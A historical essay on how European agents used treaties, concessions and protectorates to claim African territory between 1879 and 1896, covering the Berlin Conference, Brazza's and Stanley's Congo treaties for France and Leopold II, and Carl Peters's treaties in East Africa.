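# Treaties, Concessions and Deception in the European Acquisition of Africa

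## What treaties and concessions were for: rival claims and the Berlin Conference

Between about 1879 and 1896, agents of European governments, trading companies and private societies travelled through Africa asking kings, chiefs and headmen to put a name, seal or cross on written agreements. They brought home hundreds of signed agreements. Some granted a right to mine or trade, while others placed a country under a European power's protection or handed it over altogether. European governments then used the agreements as title, the legal ground on which a state or company claims territory against others. Many of the rulers who signed understood the terms differently from the written text, and some agents misled them on purpose.

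As late as the 1870s, Europeans held little in Africa beyond coastal trading posts, and officials at home kept refusing requests from traders and missionaries to expand inland, because larger territories cost money to run. Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024), in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, date the sudden rush for territory to the early 1880s, when the major powers began to fear that rivals would shut them out. In 1882 France ratified a treaty that the explorer Pierre de Brazza had made near the Congo River. Germany proclaimed protectorates over Togoland and Cameroon within ten days of each other in July 1884. Britain sent Consul Edward Hewett to collect treaties in the Niger delta, and the German adventurer Carl Peters soon did the same in East Africa for a private colonisation society.

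European powers sought treaties even though their armies were stronger than most of the African forces they might have met. They did so partly because an agent with a bundle of forms was far cheaper than a garrison, but the main reason was the danger from other Europeans. Britain could not use its military advantage over a Niger delta chief to settle a quarrel with France unless it was ready to fight France over a stretch of river that neither had properly mapped. Paine and colleagues describe this as a coordination problem. Every power would have preferred many possible divisions of the continent to a war, but the powers needed an accepted sign of who had a claim to what. Europeans had for centuries made treaties that acknowledged African rulers as sovereign, so a signed treaty was the obvious sign to use.

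The main reader of a treaty was therefore a rival foreign ministry. A parliament might also read it before ratifying it or voting money, as might investors considering shares in a company that held a concession. The ruler who signed seldom had much use for the text. An agreement that a French captain made at Zinder, in what is now Niger, in June 1895 shows how far a treaty could be written for outsiders. In the text transcribed in Afrolegends' *French Colonial Treaties in Africa* (2017), King Atikou places his country under French sovereignty and "exclusive protectorate", and in the next article he solemnly declares that he has never made a commitment to any other European power. That declaration was meant for the British and did nothing for the government of Zinder. The treaty mentions no payment to the king, and its last article put it into force at once while leaving the French government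 free to refuse ratification.

### The instruments

Five kinds of document or legal status recur, and they differ greatly in how much the African side gave up. The table uses invented clauses to show the typical wording of each.

| Instrument | Who gave it | Invented clause | What the ruler gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | A ruler, to a private party | "The King grants Mr Smith the sole right to dig for copper in the northern hills, for £200 a year." | One stated right, usually for payment. The land and its government stayed with him. |
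| Cession | A ruler, to a state or company | "The Chief gives up for ever his country and all rights of government over it." | Sovereignty, entirely. |
| Protection treaty | A ruler, to a foreign power | "The King accepts the Queen's protection and will make no agreement with any other nation without her consent." | Independent foreign relations. The text might leave his rule at home untouched. |
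| Protectorate | A European government, by declaration to other governments | "The Government gives notice that the coast between the two rivers is under its protection." | Control of external affairs, and in practice often of internal ones. |
| Charter | A European monarch, to a company | "We authorise the Company to make laws, keep police and levy duties in its territories." | Nothing in the document itself, which he did not sign. The company gained the power to govern him. |

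A company could collect treaties, which its government then used to declare a protectorate over the area, and a charter allowed the company to govern there. Peters set out with this sequence in mind, hoping his treaties would earn his society a charter from the German government.

These categories were much less distinct than a table suggests, even to the people who drew up the forms. Lord Granville, the British foreign secretary, explained in January 1885 that annexation meant taking sovereignty directly, whereas a protectorate recognised the inhabitants' right "to their own country" and took only the powers that protection required. Yet three months earlier Percy Anderson, the Foreign Office's Africa specialist, had been asking his colleagues how Britain should interpret the protection treaties it was already signing. The Germans, he pointed out, took theirs to confer an exclusive protectorate,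 and "what view should we say that we take of ours?" *Between law and history* (Craven 2015) quotes both men and describes the model treaty attached to Anderson's memorandum, which was of the kind Hewett was using. The treaty did not address sovereignty. Its first article offered the chiefs the Queen's "gracious favour and protection", the second barred them from corresponding or making agreements with foreign powers, and the third gave British consuls jurisdiction over British subjects and over foreigners under British protection.

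According to Craven, the meaning of "protectorate" then changed. The "colonial protectorate" that emerged from the diplomacy of 1884–85 allowed the protecting power to treat territory much as if the ruler had ceded it. A chief who had agreed to Hewett's fairly mild terms could find a few years later that the same wording committed him to far more. French practice was no clearer. The Zinder treaty combines sovereignty and protectorate, which Granville had carefully distinguished, in a single phrase. Surun (2014), in *Writing Sovereignty in Invisible Ink*, a study of nineteenth-century treaties between French agents and African chiefs, concludes that the European negotiators barely understood the legal frameworks they were trying to impose.

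### What the Berlin Conference required

The Berlin Conference, which sat from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885, was the one attempt to write common rules for new claims. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, and the French premier, Jules Ferry, had agreed on its agenda: free trade in the Congo basin, free navigation on the Congo and the Niger, and the formalities that would make new occupations on the African coast count as effective. Twelve European powers, the United States and the Ottoman Empire signed the resulting agreement. No African government took part. Craven notes that the organisers did not invite even Zanzibar, although the main European states acknowledged its full sovereignty at the time.

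Only two of the thirty-eight articles in the *General Act of the Conference of Berlin Concerning the Congo* (1885) deal with acquiring territory. Article 34 required a power that took possession of new territory on the African coast, or assumed a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could make any claims of their own. It did not require notice to the people who lived in the territory.

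Article 35 is the source of what writers usually call the rule of effective occupation, though it does not use that phrase. It required the signatories to ensure, in the coastal territories they occupied, "an authority sufficient to cause acquired rights to be respected" and, where it applied, freedom of trade and transit. This meant that a power needed someone on the spot who could protect a merchant's property, and that raising a flag was not enough.

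Both articles applied only to new acquisitions on the coast, where little remained unclaimed by then. They did not cover the interior, which was most of the continent. Article 34 expressly required a power to announce a new coastal protectorate, but Article 35 covered only territories "occupied". The omission of protectorates was deliberate. Other governments had noticed that British protection treaties seemed to provide for little more than consular jurisdiction, and they wanted Britain to show real authority on the ground in such places, but British diplomats successfully resisted. A government that declared a protectorate over a piece of coast therefore only had to notify the other powers, without meeting even the modest standard of administration that Article 35 set for annexed territory.

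### Kasson's proposal

Neither article mentions whether the inhabitants had agreed. One delegate, John Kasson, the American minister in Berlin, raised the matter at the session of 31 January 1885. *The Question of Aborigines in the Law and Practice of Nations* (Snow 1919), a survey prepared for the US State Department, reproduces his words from the official record. Kasson first asked what "acquired rights" meant. The presiding officer replied that the phrase covered all rights existing when a new occupation took place, whether held by private individuals or by governments. That wording might have included Africans' rights in their own land, but Snow is firm that the conference did not intend it to.

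Kasson then approved the new rules on behalf of his government "as a first step, well directed, though short". He said modern international law was moving towards recognising the right of native peoples to decide their own fate and that of their inherited land. The United States would gladly accept a broader rule that aimed at "the voluntary consent of the natives whose country is taken possession of". He made an exception for cases in which the inhabitants had provoked the aggression, which would have given considerable discretion to whoever decided what counted as provocation.

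The conference recorded the observation in its proceedings but took no further action on it. The articles it adopted did not mention consent, and the United States was the only signatory that never ratified the Act. British officials had already discussed the question in private. In December 1884 Sir Edward Hertslet, the Foreign Office librarian, advised that native consent "would not appear to be necessary on all occasions".

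Kasson was also partial. According to *Kasson (John A.)*, a biographical entry from the Belgian Royal Academy for Overseas Sciences, he ardently supported the association through which King Leopold II of Belgium was claiming the Congo, and on his own initiative he had Henry Sanford, who had worked with that association for years, appointed as his fellow delegate. A consent rule would have suited Leopold, since his agents had been gathering treaties from Congo chiefs and could produce them as proof. Kasson may still have believed in the principle, but his proposal would in practice have been a demand for more signatures, with no test of whether the signatories had understood what they signed.

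The delegates' general view of Africans is hard to reconcile with the treaties. A committee report that Snow reprints describes the indigenous populations as "scarcely qualified to defend their own interests" and gives the conference the role of their "official guardian". Yet governments that subscribed to this view went on accepting the crosses Africans put on treaties as good evidence that the signatories had given up their foreign relations, or their countries.

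### Why treaties became more valuable

With no rules for the interior and only a letter needed for a coastal protectorate, a treaty was the easiest respectable claim to make, and each power had reason to get one before its rivals did. Paine and colleagues call treaties with local rulers the "agreed-upon currency" that filled in the vague Berlin formula of effective occupation, although they rarely corresponded to any actual administration. By their count, British agents signed an average of 0.9 treaties a year with African rulers between 1808 and 1883, or about seventy in all. Between 1884 and 1893 the average was 59 a year, or nearly six hundred in a decade.

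The count does not prove that the conference caused the jump. The jump began in the year the delegates first met, when governments were already competing for territory, and Craven argues that the prospect of a conference had pushed them to claim as much as they could beforehand. Treaty-making continued while the delegates met, as the explorer Joseph Thomson made treaties for a British trading company in Sokoto and Gandu, in what is now northern Nigeria, and the rules agreed in Berlin gave no one a reason to slow down.

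A second convention, which diplomats called the principle of suzerainty, or overlordship, gave a power that held a recognised treaty with a ruler a claim to everything that ruler governed. In 1896, during a dispute with France over what became the border between Benin and Nigeria, a British official argued that rights obtained from an overlord "extended to the whole of the territory under his dominion". Rivals could challenge a treaty by showing that its signatory was someone else's subordinate. Agents therefore had good reason to exaggerate the domains of the rulers who had signed their treaties and to play down those of other rulers.

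The General Act did not give treaties this role. Because its articles on new occupations did not mention agreements with African rulers, Snow reasoned that such agreements had no effect on a state's right to sovereignty, and that no state could insist that another produce them. At most, he thought, a treaty might help to prove which power had arrived first. This is a fair reading of the text, but it fits much less well with what foreign ministries did over the following decade, when they collected hundreds of treaties and argued over whose were better. The treaties were valuable because they could help persuade other European governments to recognize a claim. The powers were competing for territory but wanted to avoid fighting each other, so proof of having arrived first mattered a great deal.

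### What the conference did not do

Many popular accounts go much further and say that the delegates divided Africa at the conference itself. Fischer's (2015) article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, *130 years ago*, opens with European leaders meeting "to divide Africa and arbitrarily draw up borders that exist to this day". *The Berlin Conference*, a school text from OER Project, likewise tells pupils that the delegates had taken it upon themselves to divide the continent between their countries.

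Most borders between African colonies were drawn after the Berlin Conference. Paine and colleagues traced the history of all 107 of them. By 1887, two years after the conference, 31 per cent existed in some form and 7 per cent had reached their final form. The median border first appeared in 1891 and was last significantly revised in 1908. European claims covered 22 per cent of the interior in 1887, 58 per cent in 1895 and 90 per cent in 1902. European powers did much of the dividing through bilateral agreements, such as the Anglo-German one of 1890 and the Anglo-Portuguese one of 1891, and the borders kept changing afterwards. In *African Borders*, a shorter summary of the work, Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet give the example of north-western Nigeria. Britain and France drew a straight line there in 1890, then redrew it in 1898 and 1904 as the location of the Yoruba states and the Sokoto Caliphate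 became relevant to the dispute. The Congo is a partial exception, because Leopold's association won recognition and the outline of a territory in side agreements concluded during the conference.

Historians have long said this. Sybil Crowe, in her 1940s history of the conference, thought its rules on new territory amounted to little more than a promise to notify the other powers. International lawyers tend to give Berlin more weight. Antony Anghie argues that it turned Africa into a conceptual *terra nullius*, land without an owner, and so silenced African claims to sovereignty. Craven compares the two views and thinks each is partly right. Crowe's complaint is more useful for the history of the treaties, because the weak rules she objected to made quickly gathered signatures worth having. A bundle of treaties would have done much less to secure a claim if the powers had agreed in 1885 that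 every protectorate, inland as well as on the coast, needed a working administration.

### The surviving record

Almost everything known about these agreements comes from the European side. Europeans usually drafted the texts, in their own languages and often from a standard form, and European ministries and companies filed the copies. The files rarely record what an interpreter told a ruler at the signing, or what the ruler asked and heard in reply, unless a missionary or rival trader reported it or the ruler later protested. The text of a treaty is therefore good evidence of what its drafter wanted another government to believe, but much weaker evidence of what the signatory agreed to.

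The Ardhi Initiative (*ardhi* is Swahili for land), a present-day digital project directed by Ng'ang'a Wahu-Mũchiri at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, set out to digitise forty sovereignty treaties between European nations and African polities, encode them so that a computer can search for patterns in their language about land, and put them online for other scholars. Its catalogue runs from a Sierra Leone treaty of 1788 to the Addis Ababa treaties of 1902, and includes an 1888 treaty with Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe. The material is slanted towards the European side. It includes agreements between Britain and Portugal about African land as well as agreements with Africans, and the only name listed for the "Mlomba Declaration" of 1889 is that of John Buchanan, a British consular official.

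*Recovering the Histories of Land Treaties in East and Southern Africa* (Wahu-Mũchiri, Wisnicki and colleagues, 2024), a related project, treats such agreements as "a European colonial technology". Its members researched them at the National Archives, the British Library and other collections in Britain, and at museums in Nairobi. They published an essay in both English and Swahili on two agreements between the British and the Maasai. Fofana (2024), in *The two faces of Franco-Sudanian Treaties*, observes that legal scholars have generally passed over African perspectives, citing a lack of sources. He then recovers some of these perspectives for the states of the Western Sudan, the inland region of West Africa where France made many of its treaties.

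## The Congo: Brazza's treaty with Makoko and the treaties made for Leopold II

The Congo widens above its last cataracts into Stanley Pool, where Kinshasa and Brazzaville now face each other. Ships from the Atlantic could not reach the Pool, but a steamer launched on it could travel about a thousand miles of open river, so the landing places there were the way into the whole basin. Two expeditions headed for them at almost the same time. Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza, an Italian-born officer in the French navy, came overland from Gabon and arrived first. Henry Morton Stanley, the journalist who had followed the river to the sea in 1877, worked up from its mouth for King Leopold II of Belgium, building a road past the cataracts.

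### Brazza and Makoko

On 10 September 1880, at a royal village north of the Pool, Brazza drew up an agreement with Iloo, the *makoko* or king of the Tio. In the French text, Iloo approved the grant of a site for a French station, ceded his territory to France and gave up his hereditary rights of supremacy. He received a French flag as a sign of the cession. On 3 October, Brazza wrote a second document at the Pool. Relying on the first, he took possession of a strip of the right bank in the presence of several chiefs who acknowledged Iloo, and handed out more flags.

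The French committee of an international society for African exploration had sent Brazza to found stations, and he had no instructions to annex anything. He used legal terms as loosely as the French negotiators further north whom Surun studied. In one short document, he combined the cession of a plot for a station, a territory and a king's supremacy, which are three different things.

Iloo's understanding of what he was granting depended on the powers a Tio king held. The historian Jan Vansina reconstructed the kingdom's politics from oral testimony and early travellers' reports. The encyclopedia article *Tio Kingdom* summarises his view that the country consisted of domains, each under its own squire or land chief, and that kingship probably grew out of this older system. The king stood above the squires in rank and ritual, but they controlled the land. On this account Iloo could hardly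 have meant to sell land, and he probably did not mean to give up his kingship. He could let a stranger settle, vouch for him to the chiefs at the Pool and take him as an ally. Brazza reported that Iloo gave him a box of earth to carry to the chief of the whites. Brazza took it as a token of cession, but it could equally have marked permission to live on the land.

Iloo also had reasons to want a Frenchman nearby. European goods reached him through a long chain of traders, each of whom took a share, and the ivory dealers at the Pool had grown rich enough to largely ignore him. A foreigner who settled there with his permission would show others that he had authority there. When Brazza returned in 1884 with the ratified treaty, Iloo received him with full ceremony, so he evidently thought the agreement still held. The welcome is weaker evidence of what he thought he had agreed to. The main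 collection of documents, *Brazza explorateur* (1972), edited by Henri Brunschwig with Vansina's help, consists of Brazza's own letters, notebooks and reports.

Brazza left the post at the Pool to a Senegalese sergeant, Malamine Camara, and a handful of men, who had no means of holding it by force. When Stanley arrived in July 1881, Malamine met him with the flag and a copy of the treaty, and the chiefs on the right bank would not deal with him. Stanley crossed over and founded Léopoldville on the left bank, which, according to the encyclopedia entry at Catholic Online, the French had not reached. France still claimed the left bank later. In *The Free State of the Congo*, the geographer Morgan traces that claim to an act of annexation by Malamine. France gave up the claim only in February 1885, in an exchange of territory.

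The French government paid little attention to the treaty until Brazza returned to Paris in the summer of 1882 and campaigned for it in lectures and in the press. Parliament ratified it in November. Swanepoel (2025), in *Britain and the Association Internationale du Congo, January 1884*, uses British archives and compares historians' explanations for the ratification, none of which depends on what Iloo had agreed to. Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher thought France wanted compensation for its loss of influence in Egypt, which Britain had occupied that summer. P. J. Cain and A. G. Hopkins replied that the French had been pushing inland from Senegal since 1879. Swanepoel prefers commercial interest, but Egypt better explains the timing, since the treaty was already two years old and France had almost no trade at the Pool to protect.

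Britain countered with a treaty of 26 February 1884 that recognised Portugal's old claim to the mouth of the river. It had made its own free-trade treaties with chiefs on the lower Congo between 1854 and 1877. In March 1884 a member of the Commons asked whether the government had consulted those chiefs about the arrangement with Portugal. According to Hansard, the under-secretary for foreign affairs replied that it had not. British merchants, France, Germany and Leopold opposed the treaty with Portugal. Britain never ratified it, and the quarrel over it led to the Berlin Conference.

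### From station sites to sovereignty

Leopold worked through a series of bodies with confusingly similar names. The International African Association grew out of a conference of geographers and philanthropists that he hosted in Brussels in 1876, and its declared aims were exploration and the suppression of the slave trade. It was followed by a Committee for Studies of the Upper Congo, which engaged Stanley. In 1882 the Committee became the International Association of the Congo, usually called the Association. Swanepoel notes that the original African Association met only once. Its name and its flag, a gold star on blue, still continued to appear on the treaties.

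Stanley's first agreements were modest. In 1879 he agreed with the chiefs of Vivi, on the lower Congo, on a site for a station in return for a down payment and a monthly rent. Such an agreement protected the station against its neighbours but not against a European state with a treaty of cession, as Brazza's success showed. In October 1882, when Brazza's treaty dominated discussion of Africa in Paris, Leopold wrote to his adviser Colonel Maximilien Strauch that treaties should be as brief as possible and should grant everything in a couple of articles.

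Stanley's *The Congo* (1885) prints several of the resulting agreements from the spring of 1884, when he was marching down to the coast on his way home. Four were made within twenty-five days.

| Date (1884) | Chiefs of | What they granted | What they were to receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Nzungi | Recognition of the Association's sovereignty; a toll-free road; obedience to its decisions on their "welfare" and "possessions" | Nothing stated |
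| 31 March | Voonda | The same recognition, the right to collect taxes, and all questions of government | Subsidies of unstated size, forfeit if they broke the agreement |
| 1 April | Ngombi and Mafela | All sovereign rights for ever, with labour, tolls, minerals, forests, game and fishing | One piece of cloth a month for each signing chief, and a present |
| 19 April | Pallaballa | "Suzerainty", and control of all dealings with strangers | The monthly pay promised in an earlier treaty |

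The Pallaballa agreement explained an older one. In January 1883 the same chiefs had put their marks to a treaty with Lieutenant Van de Velde, another of Leopold's agents, that contained the words "Cession of Territory". Fifteen months later Stanley had them sign a supplement, witnessed by a missionary, declaring that the phrase meant the purchase only of the suzerainty, not of the soil. The first treaty had probably caused trouble, or no one would have needed a supplement. The chiefs kept their land and their pay stayed the same, but the supplement also spelled out powers that they may not have known they were selling. The Association would now decide which Europeans could settle in the district and would govern everything that concerned strangers there.

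Stanley describes his treaties in milder terms than the printed forms do. At Mbimbi, where the chiefs wanted his advice on how to attack their neighbours at Ngombi, he lectured them on keeping the road open and then made a treaty. He writes that the chiefs undertook to "abstain from acts of aggression and violence against their neighbours" in return for monthly cloth, and he refers readers to the printed forms for the terms of this and similar negotiations. The first form is the Nzungi agreement, in which the chiefs recognise a foreign sovereign. If Stanley described the terms to the chiefs as he described them to his readers, they would have thought they were being paid to keep the peace.

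The payments would have supported that impression. The chiefs at the Nselo ferry also received monthly cloth from Stanley, for carrying his caravans across the river. Chiefs received monthly cloth for providing a service or leaving the road open, so a chief had no reason to infer from a regular payment that he was no longer sovereign.

### The treaty with Ngombi and Mafela

The agreement of 1 April 1884 is the fullest that Stanley prints. The senior chiefs, Tonki of Ngombi and Mampuya of Mafela, made their marks at South Manyanga, one of the Association's stations. Stanley signed for the Association. Two of its European agents and Dualla, Stanley's Somali attendant, witnessed the agreement.

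**Sovereignty and labour.** In Article I the chiefs, "freely of their own accord" and for their heirs for ever, give up "the sovereignty and all sovereign and governing rights to all their territories". They promise to help the Association govern and to secure obedience to its laws. They also promise to assist "by labour or otherwise" in any works or expeditions it undertakes there at any time. The article sets no limit on the labour and mentions no wage. The Association needed this labour because porters carried everything bound for the Pool on their heads. Morgan reports that about 1,200 local porters were carrying loads there by early 1885, roughly half of them carrying parts of a dismantled steamer. The Association expected to depend entirely on local porters once its Zanzibari carriers had gone home.

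Article II commits the chiefs to join forces with the Association against forcible intrusion by foreigners "of any nationality or colour". The most likely European intruders were the French.

Article III sets the boundaries as "about" the whole of both countries, together with any others tributary to them, so the Association obtained a claim to places whose own chiefs were not present. Tonki and Mampuya declare that all of it belongs absolutely to them and that they can freely dispose of it. A European lawyer would look for that declaration, since nobody can cede what he does not own. They also promise never to make treaties with strangers, or grants or sales to them, without permission. The article then gives the Association, as its absolute property, every road and waterway, the tolls on them, all game, fishing, mining and forest rights, and any unoccupied land it might choose later.

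Article IV gave each chief who signed one piece of cloth a month and a present on the day of signing, in full settlement of all claims. Two chiefs signed, so the Association owed twenty-four pieces of cloth a year for the two countries. Later in the same journey, Stanley found more than 400 bales getting wet under a rotten roof at Isangila, where the agent in charge was unrolling them to dry.

In Article V, the Association promises prosperity and protection from oppression, and agrees to take occupied and cultivated land only by mutual agreement. It also authorises the chiefs to fly the flag, settle local disputes and maintain the Association's authority. Until that day, Tonki and Mampuya had settled disputes in their own right. They now did so as the Association's delegates, but they may not have noticed any change because the work was the same.

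According to Surun, Anghie reads treaties of this sort as texts in disappearing ink, which display African sovereignty and erase it at the same time. Surun thinks this reading underestimates the part African signatories played in drafting, and the French treaties she studies from Senegal support her objection. Anghie's reading fits the Ngombi treaty much better. The chiefs appear in it as absolute owners only until they transfer everything, and nothing in the wording suggests that they helped shape it. Surun herself notes that the French in West Africa used nothing equivalent to Stanley's standardised printed forms.

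### How many treaties

Popular accounts usually say that Stanley collected about 450 treaties. History Is Now Magazine, for instance, gives "more than 450" without a source. The number almost certainly comes from Stanley, who wrote that the Association held treaties with more than 450 independent chiefs. Later writers reported his count of chiefs as a count of treaties.

The difference is large because a single paper could carry many marks. *The Congo* includes the articles of a "New Confederacy", under which dozens of districts adopted the Association's flag and agreed to raise one man in two for a common force, which the Association's chief agent in Africa would organise and arm. About 300 names follow, under a heading that describes them all as chiefs. At least two names appear twice, and several are titles, such as Kapita, from the Portuguese for captain.

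Chiefs in some places also signed more than once, as at Pallaballa in 1883 and 1884. In the Voonda agreement, dated 31 March, the chiefs do precisely what those of Ngombi "have already done", but the Ngombi treaty is dated 1 April. Either Ngombi's chiefs had signed something earlier or Stanley was careless about dates. Voonda's chiefs sent servants to make their marks for them.

Several hundred chiefs, or men whom Stanley's party took for chiefs, put their marks to agreements for Leopold. The number of marks is not a reliable guide to the number of separate treaties, and there is no good reason to think there were 450. Stanley noted that a Mr Morgan, very probably the geographer, carried the original documents of the Confederacy to Brussels.

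### The legal opinions and the American Senate

In 1883 Leopold's circle set out to have governments recognise the sovereign rights in these papers. The obvious objection was that the Association was a private body with no state or charter behind it.

Morgan names Professor Arntz of the University of Brussels and Sir Travers Twiss, formerly the British Crown's chief adviser on international law, as the jurists who addressed whether a society can be a sovereign. Émile de Laveleye, a Belgian economist who had attended the 1876 conference, also wrote in support of the enterprise, but his subject was making the Congo neutral. The argument for the Association was that the chiefs were independent, that an independent ruler may give up his rights, and that no rule of international law forbids a private association to receive them. On this argument, recognition by other governments acknowledges a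 title that already exists.

The jurists cited the British North Borneo Company and Liberia as precedents, but neither closely matches the Association. The company had a British charter and answered to London. Private Americans had founded Liberia, but its settlers made it a republic and governed it themselves. Nobody proposed that the people of Ngombi should govern the Congo, and the Association's members, if it had any besides Leopold, lived in Europe.

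Liberia was nevertheless the right example for Washington, where Leopold sent Henry Sanford, a former American minister in Brussels, in November 1883. Senator John Morgan of Alabama, the most quoted authority for the geographer's argument, wrote the report of the Senate's foreign relations committee. He hoped that black Americans might emigrate to Africa, and he cited Liberia as proof that private persons could found states in "barbarous countries" with the consent of the local authorities. The report promised hospitality to the commerce of all nations. According to the report, the Association had obtained only "the right of occupancy of several places for their stations and depots" and such powers as the local governments had delegated to it to carry out its good purposes.

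The report, dated 26 March 1884, described the Association to the senators as a chain of trading posts with a flag. But on the same day, by Stanley's dating, the chiefs of Nzungi recognised the Association's sovereignty and bound their successors to its decisions.

On 22 April the United States recognised that flag as the flag of a friendly government. Swanepoel, following the historian Sybil Crowe, writes that Leopold promised free trade in return but never meant to keep his word, since his agents were then signing treaties that granted monopolies. In January Sir Thomas Lister of the Foreign Office had already remarked that the wording of the treaties he had seen was "certainly calculated to convey the idea of strict monopoly". On 5 May a member of the Commons asked whether the Association's recent treaties excluded all traders except its own. According to Hansard, the under-secretary answered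 "Yes, Sir" and undertook to lay the treaties before Parliament.

### The French option and the other recognitions

France reached an agreement with the Association on 23 April, the day after the United States did. It agreed to respect the Association's stations and territories. In exchange, the Association promised France the first option to buy its possessions if it ever had to sell them. The French expected to use the option soon because they believed the Association was close to bankruptcy.

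The agreement helped Leopold by giving even governments that disliked the Association a reason to keep it from failing. Until then, the danger for British and German merchants had been Portuguese control of the river mouth. Now, if the Association failed, the whole basin would pass to France, which would impose its own tariffs. Crowe called the agreement a masterstroke, and events over the following months support her judgment.

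British officials were furious. Lister wrote in July that the Association "cheats the natives out of their lands and sovereign rights" to sell them to the highest bidder, and he wanted to send its treaties to Bismarck to show him this. Granville held the dispatch back when he heard that Bismarck was planning a conference. Germany recognised the Association on 8 November, a week before the conference opened. Bismarck then pressed Britain to do the same, and the British ambassador in Berlin warned on 1 December that refusing could lose Britain German goodwill on matters of the highest importance.

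The Foreign Office still had to explain how it could recognise something it did not think was a state. Lister pointed out that one usually wanted to know a new state's boundaries and see proof of its claims. Sir Julian Pauncefote, the permanent under-secretary, first proposed provisionally recognising an "inchoate state", which he admitted would be a novelty. By 2 December he was arguing instead that the treaties had created free states, whose peoples kept their sovereignty and had chosen the Association to govern for them, so Britain could recognise the flag of those states. Britain did so on 16 December.

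Pauncefote's theory had some support in the New Confederacy, where chiefs unite under a common flag. It does not fit the Ngombi treaty, in which the chiefs keep no sovereignty that the Association could exercise on their behalf. The Association did not hold to the theory either. In a declaration to Belgium on 23 February 1885, which the Belgian government laid before the Chambre des Représentants in *Déclarations du 23 février 1885*, it stated that "legitimate sovereigns" had ceded vast territories to it in full sovereignty. In the British version, made ten weeks earlier and based on the same papers, the chiefs had delegated their powers rather than sold them.

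By then Italy, Austria-Hungary, the Netherlands, Spain, Russia, Sweden and Norway, Portugal and Denmark had also signed. The agreements with France and Portugal also drew borders. According to Morgan, the Association kept the left bank of the Pool but gave France the whole Kwilu-Niadi valley, where the Association had built eighteen stations. It had also made treaties in the valley, and the negotiators in Europe put chiefs who had accepted its flag under the French one without asking them.

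In *The Belgian Congo and the Berlin Act*, the British constitutional lawyer Arthur Berriedale Keith (1919) held that the new state did not, in strict law, owe its existence to the Berlin meeting, but would never have come into being without it. Similarly, every recognition formally rested on the treaties, but the governments that granted recognition were thinking about France, Portugal and Bismarck.

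### Deceit: the documented and the repeated

The best-known stories about these treaties describe conjuring tricks that agents played on chiefs. One agent hides an electric battery under his coat so that his handshake knocks a chief off balance. Another lights a cigar with a magnifying glass and explains that the sun will burn the village if he asks it to. A third palms the bullet before he is shot at, then shakes it out of his shoe. All three stories come from the open letter that George Washington Williams, a black American historian, addressed to Leopold in 1890 after travelling through the Congo. Williams was a serious investigator, and much of what he reported about the state's conduct proved accurate. But he arrived six years after the treaties and was repeating what others had told him about the tricks. They may have happened, but nothing connects them with the signing of any particular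 treaty.

Other claims have even less support. The History Is Now article also says that Leopold's side replaced or killed chiefs who refused to sign, but it gives no names or places. Its statement that chiefs received alcohol as well as cloth is plausible, because gin was an ordinary trade good on the lower river. However, the agreements Stanley printed specify only cloth or unnamed subsidies.

The charge that Leopold's staff altered a treaty before the Americans saw it became widely known through Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998). In that account, Leopold's staff removed the trade monopoly from the copy that Sanford showed in Washington, without Sanford's knowledge. This would explain why the Senate committee described an open door while the Foreign Office, which had other copies, saw a monopoly. Proving it would require comparing the American copy with the signed original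 of the same treaty, because Stanley and his colleagues used several forms, and an honest copy of a mild one would have misled the senators nearly as well. The Americans certainly got a false impression, probably from an altered text.

The humanitarian front is much better documented, because Leopold's officials put it in writing. When the French option alarmed the British government, his cabinet secretary, Jules Devaux, assured it that the Association's objects were "purely philanthropic" and that, by the king's irrevocable decision, the Association would never become a commercial undertaking. Less than four weeks earlier, the Ngombi treaty had made the mines, forests and tolls of two countries the Association's absolute property. Swanepoel cites the historian Vincent Viaene, who judged that Leopold ultimately wanted direct income from a tropical dependency.

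Some of those who repeated the philanthropic claims had reason to know better. On 1 February 1885 the ambassador in Berlin told Granville that the Association's agents had flogged runaway Hausa workers, British subjects from the Gold Coast, with a hippopotamus-hide whip, and that one of them had died after 600 lashes. At their closing session at the end of that month, the delegates in Berlin applauded the Association's noble aspirations. In April Granville allowed Leopold to recruit replacements for the Hausa in Sierra Leone.

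## Carl Peters's treaties in East Africa, 1884

Carl Peters, a 28-year-old German historian and philosopher, went to East Africa in 1884 with three companions, about 65,000 marks and no official backing. Leopold's agents had the king's money and several years to revise their treaty forms. Peters spent only five weeks on the mainland, yet the treaties he made there gave Germany the core of what became its largest colony.

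### An expedition that Berlin disowned

Peters helped found the Society for German Colonization in Berlin in the spring of 1884. Germany already had an association that campaigned for colonies, but Peters and his friends wanted to acquire one themselves. They had trouble deciding where. Kurtze (1913), whose history *Die Deutsch-Ostafrikanische Gesellschaft* draws on the files of the company the Society became, describes schemes for Argentina, the Kuango river and the hinterland of Mossamedes in Portuguese Angola. The larger subscribers approved the Angolan plan in August. When the government made clear that it disliked the plan, the Society's committee dropped it and, without asking the subscribers again, voted on 16 September to acquire land in Usagara, inland from Zanzibar, or failing that somewhere else on the east coast.

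The Foreign Office had already rejected several of Peters's proposals, so on 20 September he wrote to announce the expedition instead of requesting support, and left without waiting for an answer. *Inadvertent Annexation in East Africa* suggests that the Society's leaders feared a revolt among their backers if nothing happened soon. Peters sailed from Trieste on 1 October with a lawyer named Carl Jühlke, a young merchant named August Otto, and Count Joachim von Pfeil, who had farmed in Natal and had suggested Usagara. The official reply was waiting in Zanzibar when they landed on 4 November. In wording approved by Bismarck, the government stated that it had given them no encouragement, that they could not count on protection for any territory they claimed, and that they were there at their own risk.

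Peters and his companions crossed to the mainland by dhow on 10 November and marched inland from Saadani two days later. They had left much of their food behind to make room for gifts, and lacked medicine. Peters burnt his foot and had to travel in a hammock, and sick porters abandoned the caravan. Otto died in a goat shed in Usagara. Peters left Pfeil behind, and Pfeil probably survived only because a French scientist found him. On 17 December, thirty-seven days after leaving Zanzibar, Peters and Jühlke reached a French mission at Bagamoyo, starving and very ill. By Kurtze's count, they had concluded twelve treaties with ten chiefs.

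### How the expedition made a treaty

Peters's expedition made twelve treaties in five weeks, or about one every three days including marching, and saved time by following much the same routine everywhere. The Germans asked a chief for permission to camp on his land, spread rumours among his people about Peters's extraordinary power and influence, and then handed out rum and gifts. *Karl Peters, Prince De Bismarck et L'ostafrika* (Ba, 2015) mentions old braided hussar jackets among the gifts. The chief put his mark on a treaty and the Germans raised their flag. Peters gave a short speech, the party cheered the kaiser and fired three volleys, and the caravan moved on to the next chiefdom.

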